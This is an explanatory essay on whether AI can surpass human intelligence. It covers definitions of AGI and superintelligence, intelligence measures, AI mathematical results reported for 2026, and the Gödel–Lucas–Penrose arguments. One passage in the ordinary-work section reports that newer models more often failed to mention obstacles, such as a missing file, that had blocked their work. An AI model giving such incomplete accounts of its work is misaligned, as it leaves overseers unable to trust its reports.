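# Can AI Surpass Human Intelligence with Today's Mathematics and Hardware?

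## What would it mean for AI to surpass human intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do mental work. Since the field began in the 1950s, researchers have asked whether such machines could match and then surpass human intelligence. Many of the largest AI companies now aim to build human-level AI within the next decade. Some mathematicians, philosophers and engineers argue that AI cannot match human intelligence, or cannot surpass it, with today's algorithms and chips. They base their arguments on logic, complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem demands), the dynamics of the brain, the design of neural networks, the human origin of training data and the physics of computing. A *limit argument* is any argument that some feature of mathematics, software or hardware keeps AI at or below human intelligence.

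Whether such an argument works depends a good deal on which machines it is about and on what "surpass" means.

### The machines in question

Nearly all leading AI systems are built in the same basic way, called the *current paradigm*. They use a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Data enters the first layer as numbers, and each layer transforms what it receives and passes the result on. A program sets the weights automatically during training. The network makes a prediction, and the program measures the error, calculates what small change to each weight would have reduced it, and makes those changes. This method is called gradient descent. Most leading models use a network design called the transformer, which processes a sequence through a fixed number of layers. For a language model, the sequence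 is text split into words and pieces of words. A mechanism called attention calculates how much each part of the sequence matters for interpreting the others.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of AI development. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across billions or trillions of examples, most of them human work. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Developers then refine it, in large part by reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes instead of training the model to imitate examples. The model attempts a task, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring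 attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, software can often score the attempts, so no human has to supply a worked solution.

A finished model can also use a chain of thought and tools. A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model generates and takes back in as input before it produces an answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of successive steps for each piece of text, and a chain of thought lets it do more steps before answering. Tools include a web browser, an external memory and a computer on which to run programs. A model that pursues a goal through repeated use of tools is an agent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after pretraining and from extra computation during use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data.

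Today's AI runs on digital chips, which store a model's weights in memory and do arithmetic in separate circuits, so the weights have to be moved to those circuits whenever they are needed. In a brain, the connections that store what an animal has learned also carry the signals. Moving weights around a chip takes time and energy, and some arguments for limits on AI start from this.

### Four meanings of "surpass"

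There is no agreed definition of human-level AI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the definitions that companies have published and finds that the human standard varies. OpenAI's definition refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and Google's to matching them at most cognitive tasks. In either definition, "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a random person or an average one. Some discussions seem to compare AI with humanity as a whole.

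The easiest standard for AI to meet is outperforming people in one domain. Search engines have recalled more facts than any individual for over a decade, as Fletcher and Khan point out, but they aren't considered generally intelligent. A second standard is outperforming a typical person across most cognitive tasks. A third is outperforming the best experts in each field, and a fourth is outperforming large groups of experts.

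*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly from the AI company Google DeepMind, gives reasonably careful definitions of the second and fourth of these. It defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. Since current models already exceed people at many things, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at some tasks. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each excels in a single domain. A system that matched human experts on virtually all tasks but did not exceed them would fall between AGI and ASI.

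Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large group means tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and that an ASI should need a tenth of that time or less. The definition needs a cut-off date because human ability grows with human tools. Without one, the experts could never lose, since they could first build an ASI and let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system counts as ASI once adding a large group of people to it makes no difference to the result. They set it aside, partly because it could become much harder to meet if AI keeps making people more capable.

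These meanings differ greatly. Even if AI will never outdo a research field of 30,000 people, a machine could still outdo any one of them.

### Two ways to measure intelligence

All four meanings compare performance on "tasks" without saying which tasks count or how much. The most ambitious attempt to fix this is a measure that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the phrase into a formula:

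Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. A program qualifies, and so does a person at a keyboard.
- μ is one environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The reward defines the goal, so chess, a maze and a stock market can all be environments.
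- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth. Simple environments therefore count most, but an agent must do well in many environments to score well overall. A program that plays only chess scores almost nothing, however well it plays, because chess is one lightly weighted term among infinitely many.

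Nobody can compute this score. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program that might do the same job, but some of those programs never stop, and no general procedure can tell which ones. The score also sums over infinitely many environments. A definition can still be sound even if tests can only sample what it defines.

The measure's dependence on a reference computer is a better reason to reject it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that for any fixed policy, however foolish, one can design a reference computer on which that policy scores almost as high as any agent can. Such a computer puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter is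 one of its two inventors. Genewein and colleagues, who include both inventors, reply that any such computer can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the choice is often considered irrelevant in the limit. They concede that it may matter in practice, and they use the score only to formally ground the idea that intelligence is a continuum.

The weights are also a problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. If intelligence is mainly about coping with complicated worlds, the weights favor the wrong environments.

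In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejects scoring agents on one absolute scale. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, that we can meaningfully assess intelligence only on human-relevant tasks, and that skill is the wrong thing to measure. Developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. For example, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one it has stored could master any video game with unlimited data, yet have almost no ability to handle anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar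 tasks, the more intelligent is the one that ends up better at them.

Chollet built a set of puzzles, ARC, to test this. They presuppose only concepts that infants seem to be born with: objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. The latest version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small interactive games without instructions. The test scores each level by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number a player needs on first exposure, then squaring the result, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

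That result is hard to interpret under Chollet's own definition, which discounts skill that comes from prior knowledge and experience. The count starts when the game starts, so it leaves out everything the model absorbed in training. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. Both points are fair, though the second applies whether machines or people are ahead.

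Although the two measures differ, neither sets human intelligence as the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can fully implement, has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score by definition. Chollet sees no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. Anyone who argues that AI cannot surpass human intelligence therefore has to support that limit on grounds other than these measures.

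### What a limit argument has to show

Arguments that AI has limits vary widely in strength. The strongest claim is that no computer, whatever its program, could surpass human intelligence. The physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may depend on physics no computer can simulate would lend some support to this claim. A weaker claim is that the current paradigm cannot surpass human intelligence, though some other design might. Genewein and colleagues find no fundamental theoretical obstacle that would keep the current paradigm from reaching ASI, but they call their arguments incomplete and do not rule out that one will appear. The current weaknesses they list are continual learning (gaining lasting new knowledge during use without losing earlier knowledge), very long tasks and robust planning.

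The third claim is that AI could surpass humans, but that doing so would take too much computing power. For example, programs that approximate AIXI improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need very rapid increases in computing power to make steady gains in intelligence.

A superhuman machine of any design would refute the first claim, but refuting the second would take one built on the current recipe. Claims about cost need a date, because Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, a figure they consider conservative. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

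Any argument that a limit prevents AI from surpassing human intelligence must pass a *three-part test* to succeed: the limit must apply to the machines people actually build, it must not apply equally to humans, and it must take effect at or below human level.

The first condition excludes proofs that apply only to simplified versions of AI systems. A theorem about a transformer that answers in a single pass may not hold for one that generates a long chain of thought and runs programs along the way. The second excludes many of the broadest limits. Even an ASI could not send signals faster than light, erase information without spending energy, or decide for every program whether it will halt. People cannot do the first two either, and there is no accepted evidence that they can do the third. The last condition excludes limits far above the level of the best human experts, since these give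 no reason to expect machines to stop below that level. Limits from complexity theory often fail this condition because many of them describe the worst case, and approximate methods can do well on the cases that come up in practice.

Chess illustrates the test, because a machine can surpass humans at it without playing perfectly. The game is finite, so in principle every position has a best move, and a machine that could follow every line of play to its end would find it. But there are roughly 10^44 legal positions, and a computer that examined a billion billion of them each second would need about three billion billion years. Better methods would reduce the work, but nobody has come near a full solution, and no machine today can play provably perfect chess.

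The limit on playing provably perfect chess is real and applies to actual chess programs, so the argument meets the first condition. It fails the second because no grandmaster can play provably perfect chess either. It fails the third because perfect play is far above the best human play, which leaves plenty of room for programs that are imperfect but better than any human. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level in 1997, when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and today's chess programs beat every human player without proving that their moves are best. The argument would be a good one if every program lost track of the board after forty moves, for some reason that no engineer could remove, and grandmasters did not.

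## Where has AI already passed human experts, and where has it not?

IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess. The systems that overtook mathematicians in 2026 are mostly general-purpose language models, closely related to the ones people use to draft emails, so their results bear much more directly on whether the current paradigm is limited to human-level ability. AI has solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but there is little evidence that it can do an ordinary office job better than a competent employee.

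### Mathematics

Open problems are a demanding test of AI because solving one means succeeding where everyone who tried before has failed. The forum post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of results by AI and by people who relied heavily on it. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and in their best earlier year they resolved four. Ranking by mentions matters because it selects problems that have probably received serious attention, while many other open problems remain unsolved only because few people have worked on them.

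The most famous result of the period is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's Claude models and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. This implies that the standard estimate of how many prime numbers lie below x is off by at most about √x, times a logarithmic factor.

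The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language precise enough for a program to check every step. That is likely more than all the Lean code humans have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nobody could referee it by reading it, so mathematicians relied on software. They first had to make sure that Alpöge had proved the right statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, explains that two independent programs compared his theorem with the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library whose wording experts had already vetted. Several separate proof checkers then accepted the argument, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also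 found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden extra assumption.

It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to AI. Alpöge is a research mathematician, and he worked alongside the models. Williams also reports that mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI. If that draft is correct, a person proved the same theorem unaided at about the same time, which would make the Riemann hypothesis a weaker example of AI going beyond what people can do.

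A release by OpenAI on 6 October 2026 is better evidence of breadth. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems, and withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of them. Each result took an average of about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

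Some of these proofs deserve more trust than others. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Fourteen manuscripts needed repairs, though that is normal in research mathematics. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is hard to tell how much people helped.

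Counterexamples can sometimes be found by trying enough cases, but they made up only 21% of OpenAI's results, so searching for them doesn't explain most of the model's success. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder finds that counterexamples account for a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

The quality of the solutions surprised specialists, as did the quantity. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens writes that one of the results, a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, had seemed "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques, borrowed from the study of dynamical systems, in the solutions to two otherwise almost unrelated problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), his account of the release, the computer scientist Aaronson writes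 that he knows of no direct applications, though he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas.

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, which a computer can check, followed a day later. The result implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle through every direction. This allows an unusually direct comparison with human mathematicians, who settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

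Benchmarks have largely stopped being informative compared with the open problems, which nobody had solved before. The hardest level of FrontierMath, a test by the research group Epoch AI, is Tier 4, which consists of research-level problems. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. That is impressive, but somebody already knew the answer to every problem in the test.

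### Persuasion and unfamiliar games

AI has beaten professionals at persuasion as well as mathematics. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are the more convincing measure because people had to give up money, not just report that an argument had persuaded them.

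Until recently, the games in ARC-AGI-3 were a good example of something easy for people, who can solve all of them, but very hard for AI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI then turned on two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available from move to move, and the other condensed long histories to fit into its input. With both settings on, the same model finished all six levels.

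GPT-6 Astra shows the same dependence. ARC Prize measured its score at 99.9% with comparable settings and 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The higher figure is probably the fairer comparison, because a person playing the games also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. But unlike a person, the model has that memory only if somebody builds suitable software around it.

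Much smaller systems are catching up. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with a freely available model, a single graphics card, no internet access and no training on the test games. It tested guesses about the rules with a few moves, then recorded in a file which rules it had confirmed and which it had ruled out. In the older ARC-AGI-2, the player must infer a rule from a few pairs of grids. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in one year.

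### Ordinary work, long projects and robots

A model that gets nearly every FrontierMath problem right still loses more than a quarter of the marks on routine computer work. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate ordinary software, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Without a human score on the same tasks, these results don't establish that people do better.

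Reliable workers also report the problems they run into. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduce these omissions. Until they are rare, somebody has to check the work, and a sales report that leaves out a region without saying so may cost more to fix than one that never arrived.

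Task length alone does not seem to be the obstacle. Genewein and colleagues count very long tasks among AI's current weaknesses, but they also cite the conversion of Bun, a programming tool of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In that job, an agent can check the new program against the old one at any point, whereas a team planning a new product has no existing version to check its plan against.

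None of these results involves a robot. A machine could be the best mathematician in the world and still be unable to load a dishwasher. This matters a great deal if "human intelligence" includes skill with the hands, but less for the definitions of AGI and ASI, which concern cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues leave robotics out of their forecasts.

### Why the profile is uneven

A computer can check quickly, exactly and with few resources whether an attempt at a proof, a program or a game has succeeded. In July 2026, a Claude model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, on a Sunday afternoon. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the result by Monday morning in London. By contrast, a new school curriculum might take a decade to judge, and people would still disagree about whether it worked.

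Exact feedback helps during reinforcement learning because a proof checker can score millions of attempts consistently, and persuasive wording doesn't affect the score. Human graders are slow and expensive, and a model may learn to please them instead of doing the job well.

A checker also helps when the model is in use. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in every hundred attempts. With a checker that recognises a correct proof, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. Without a checker, the same 300 attempts yield about three correct proofs mixed in with 297 wrong ones. Failed attempts do little harm in mathematics. The model in OpenAI's October release solved about 6% of the 4,000 problems, and the failures wasted only computing time, whereas the same success rate would be unacceptable for an accountant preparing tax returns.

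Errors also build up in long tasks that nobody can check along the way. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). People make mistakes too, and the calculation assumes that the agent never notices its own, but it helps explain why a model can look excellent on short tasks and unreliable over a working week.

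The same explanation fits a contrast within mathematics. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether anyone can learn from it. Alpöge's proof is certainly correct, but Williams finds it too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that are useful elsewhere. If the aim of mathematics is understanding, as djbinder roughly describes it, then AI has passed human experts at the part of the work that a computer can check.

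Persuasion fits this pattern less well, because AI outperformed professionals even though no program can score an argument the way Lean checks a proof. Perhaps a very large stock of human arguments, facts on every subject, and unlimited patience are enough. Whatever the reason, exact feedback seems very helpful to AI but not strictly necessary.

### What remains for limit arguments to explain

The mathematical results show that systems built in the current paradigm can exceed human experts in at least one intellectual field. Any argument for a limit that would apply equally to mathematics must therefore fail the three-part test. Someone could still argue for a limit in fields where machines have not passed experts, but would have to explain why it holds for running a company and not for number theory. Slow and vague feedback would be a sensible explanation, but it concerns how developers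 train models and could matter less if they find better ways to score open-ended work.

Whether AI surpasses human experts in general is still an open question. On the Riemann hypothesis, AI was competing with every number theorist since 1859, a group about as large as the one in the definition of ASI, but that definition also requires success at virtually all tasks. Even whether AI has met the lower standard of AGI is disputed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described GPT-6 Astra as AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the current paradigm, finds the model impressive but rejects the label. He suspects that it does best where answers can be verified, and expects plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

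People also disagree about how much a mathematical breakthrough would imply about AI's other abilities. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, who calls the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams takes that possibility seriously but also considers that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The current evidence fits either view. Still, it seems unwise to be confident that any field is safe from machines, given that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

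## Do Gödel's and Turing's theorems place human thought beyond computers?

The most ambitious argument for a limit on AI applies to every computer, whatever its program. It starts from two theorems of the 1930s, Gödel's about what formal proofs can establish and Turing's about what programs can compute about other programs. Everyone in the debate accepts the theorems, but they disagree about whether human minds escape the limits that the theorems place on machines.

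### The two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough for a program to check every proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters because an inconsistent system that uses ordinary logic can prove any statement.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem: any consistent formal system that can do a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statement in its own language neither proved nor disproved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the proof in detail, but the idea is short:

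1. Give every formula and every proof a code number. Claims about proofs then become claims about numbers, which the system can express.
2. Construct a sentence G that is true exactly when no number codes a proof of G.
3. Suppose the system proves G. Then some number codes that proof, and simple arithmetic confirms it, so the system also proves that G is false. A consistent system cannot do both, so it does not prove G.

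So if the system is consistent, G has no proof in it and is therefore true. Showing that the system cannot disprove G either takes a slightly stronger assumption, which a later version of the theorem removed. Adding G as a new axiom gives a larger system that proves G in one line, but that system has its own Gödel sentence. A consistent system of this kind also cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

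The other result concerns the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. If some program H could, a programmer could use it to write another program, D, that takes the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own code. D then does the opposite. It runs forever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "runs forever". When D is given its own code, whatever H answers about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

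Gödel's result also follows from the fact that no program can solve the halting problem. If a formal system proved every true statement of the form "this program never halts", and no false ones, a computer could determine whether any program halts by running it while searching the system's proofs for one that it never does. Eventually either the program would stop or the proof would turn up. Since that would solve the halting problem, no such system exists.

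### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem to attack mechanism, the view that minds are machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues roughly as follows, and Roger Penrose defended versions of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994):

1. A machine that proves theorems corresponds to a formal system.
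2. Every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a true sentence G that it cannot prove.
3. Human mathematicians can see that G is true.
4. So no such machine can do everything a human mind can do, and the mind is not such a machine.

An engineer might respond by adding G to the machine. Lucas replies that the improved machine has a new Gödel sentence. He says the same is true even if the machine keeps adding such sentences automatically forever, because some finite rule must generate them and a person can apply Gödel's method to that rule too. He is right about the mathematics, but there is wide consensus that arguments of this kind fail, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Gödel's theorem is secure, so the flaw must be in what the argument assumes about machines or people.

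### Are minds and machines formal systems?

Lucas reasons that a machine has finitely many parts and so finitely many types of operation. If each type is written down as a rule, a record of the machine's work becomes a formal proof. This correspondence is mathematically sound, but it can be very unnatural. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), a review of Penrose's second book, the philosopher David Chalmers points out that the program might simulate a whole brain. The "rules of inference" in the matching formal system could then be about as complicated as the brain itself.

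A more basic problem is that Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and language models make mistakes. A model may assert something in one conversation and deny it in the next, which makes its assertions inconsistent when taken together. Turing recognized this by 1947, when he told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). People contradict themselves too, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that they might be inconsistent machines.

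Lucas answers that human fallibility differs from the inconsistency of a formal system. An inconsistent system proves everything, whereas a person who notices a contradiction withdraws one half of it. In his view, people's inconsistencies are more like occasional malfunctions than rules they follow. Replying to nine critics, Penrose (1996) similarly accepts that individual mathematicians often get things wrong, but says that their errors are correctable and that his argument concerns what mathematicians can perceive in principle.

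That answer helps both the human side and the machine side. Putnam (1995), in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, notes that a program can also revise its conclusions about what it has proved, and that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such programs. He also objects to the move from real mathematicians to ideal ones. An argument about an ideal mathematician who never errs would not rule out a program that matched a real one, errors included, and such a program would be a great achievement.

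Lucas concedes that a sufficiently complicated artificial system might start to have a mind of its own and answer Gödel's question correctly, but he would then decline to call it a machine. This protects his conclusion about machines only by definition, and it does not rule out engineers building such a system.

### Can people see that the sentence is true?

The most common objection, which goes back to Putnam in 1960, is to the claim that people can see that G is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, a person also has to know that the system is consistent, and Lucas gives little reason to think anyone could know this about a system as complicated as a human mind.

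Experts have misjudged much simpler systems. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested in a letter to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system Church had devised. Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser later proved that system inconsistent. Putnam asks the reader to imagine the program of a mathematician's brain printed in a volume the size of the New York telephone book. Every rule the mathematician consciously relies on might be obviously valid, and still nobody could tell from the printout that the program produced only valid proofs.

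Lucas replies that people may properly assert their own consistency by informal argument, and must assume it to think at all. That may well be true, but assuming something is weaker than seeing that it is true, and a machine can make assumptions too. A language model that writes formal proofs can also write, outside any proof, that its axioms are probably consistent, and give the same reasons as a textbook.

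Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human could ever solve. His theorems are compatible with both options. He favoured the first on philosophical grounds, because he thought human reason would be irrational if it led people to ask questions they could not answer. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf similarly argued that, for all anyone knows, a person could be a computing machine but be unable to find out which one.

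### Penrose's two versions

Penrose was more careful than Lucas about what people can know. He first concluded that mathematicians do not rely on any procedure they could know to be sound (proving only true statements). Chalmers agrees but sees no threat to AI, because a mind could follow a sound procedure without being able to establish that it is sound.

Penrose finds this very implausible. Such a procedure would have to handle mathematics far beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and he sees no reason why natural selection, or an AI laboratory, would produce one when our ancestors had no use for such mathematics. His challenge was reasonable in 1996, but it looks weaker now that training has produced networks that prove theorems that human experts had failed to prove. Nobody can tell from these networks' weights whether their reasoning is reliable. They are not sound, so they are not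 a direct counterexample, but they show that an opaque procedure that nobody designed step by step can be very good at mathematics.

Penrose's second version, which most reviewers overlooked, is harder to answer. Suppose a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I trust my reasoning, so I conclude that F is sound. Then F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", must also be sound, so its Gödel sentence is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, and I have just established it using only F and the assumption that I am F, which is a contradiction. So I am not F, and the same reasoning works for any other formal system.

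Chalmers finds no obvious error here and traces the problem to the assumption "I trust my reasoning". Consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." A careful reasoner can work out that believing it would lead to a contradiction. If the reasoner is also certain that it never contradicts itself, it concludes that it does not believe the sentence, which is what the sentence states. It therefore comes to believe the sentence and contradicts itself. The contradiction comes from the reasoner's certainty that it is sound. The argument doesn't assume that the reasoner is a computer, so a non-computational mind with the same certainty would also contradict itself.

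Penrose replies that the paradox disappears if the beliefs are restricted to statements that a particular computation never halts, because the sentence that causes the paradox is not of that form. His example of a system that can safely trust itself is an oracle, a hypothetical device that by definition answers all such questions correctly. The example shows that a system can trust itself without contradiction, but not that human mathematicians, who are nothing like an oracle, are entitled to the same trust.

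One can agree with Penrose's conclusion without accepting his argument. The logician Solomon Feferman thought it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, but in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, Feferman (1995) says that Penrose's argument did not strengthen this view for him. He lists a series of technical errors, most of which Penrose accepted, and grants that correcting them would not change Penrose's main case. His deeper objection is that mathematicians don't search through proofs mechanically. They use insight, rules of thumb and experience, and check a proof only after finding it. That is a fair description of how mathematicians find proofs, but it leaves open whether a program could find them in a similar way.

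### Quantum physics in the brain

Penrose argued that if thought is not computable and the brain is a physical object, then some physical process in the brain must not be computable either. Most known physical laws are computable, so he looked for a gap in them and found one in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, but a measurement yields only one of them. Physicists call this collapse and disagree about what happens during it. In the standard theory the outcome is random, which would do little to explain mathematical insight. Penrose proposed that gravity causes collapse even when nobody measures anything, and that a non-computable process selects the outcome. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process occurs in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

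The evidence for this proposal is poor. Superpositions are hard to sustain in a warm brain. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that one would last no more than about 10^−13 seconds, while neurons work over milliseconds. Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions and calculate much longer times. In 2020 an underground experiment in Italy looked for the faint radiation predicted by the simplest model of gravity-driven collapse and did not find it, though the result did not rule out other versions of the idea. Two philosophers had earlier criticised the proposal's logic, physics and biology, and Penrose and Hameroff called their arguments misleading and in some respects factually incorrect.

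Better evidence of quantum effects in neurons wouldn't show that human thought is beyond computers, because an ordinary computer can in principle calculate everything that standard quantum mechanics predicts, however slowly. Penrose's argument requires a process that no computer could simulate, and nobody has observed one. Putnam notes that Penrose admits he cannot say how a physically possible brain would carry out such a process. If one did exist, engineers might learn to use it, in which case it would limit today's chips but not artificial minds in general.

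### The popular version of 2026

A simpler argument reached a wide audience in September 2026, when InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence"), a Ukrainian news item, relayed an article from the science site Futura on why AI will never surpass humans. The argument is that an AI is a computing system, so the halting problem applies to it, and some problems will remain beyond it however fast it runs. The item also cites a theorem by the mathematician Henry Rice to argue that no AI could ever fully check another AI.

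Rice's theorem extends the halting problem to nearly every question about what programs do. Salvo's *Cannot Compute* uses the example of whether a program will ever print the number 3. Suppose a checker could answer this for all programs. To find out whether a program P halts, one could write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints 3. The new program prints 3 exactly when P halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

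The three-part test shows where the popular argument goes wrong. The limit does apply to real machines, at least for practical purposes. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and a computer with fixed memory must eventually stop or repeat itself. But even 300 bits of memory have about 10^90 possible states, so waiting to see which happens is impractical.

The argument fails the second condition because nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem either. Mathematicians can write a program that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, and until 2026 nobody could say whether it would halt. The argument also fails the third condition, because a procedure that settles every case is far beyond what people can do. A machine could be much better than us at predicting what programs do and still fail on some of them.

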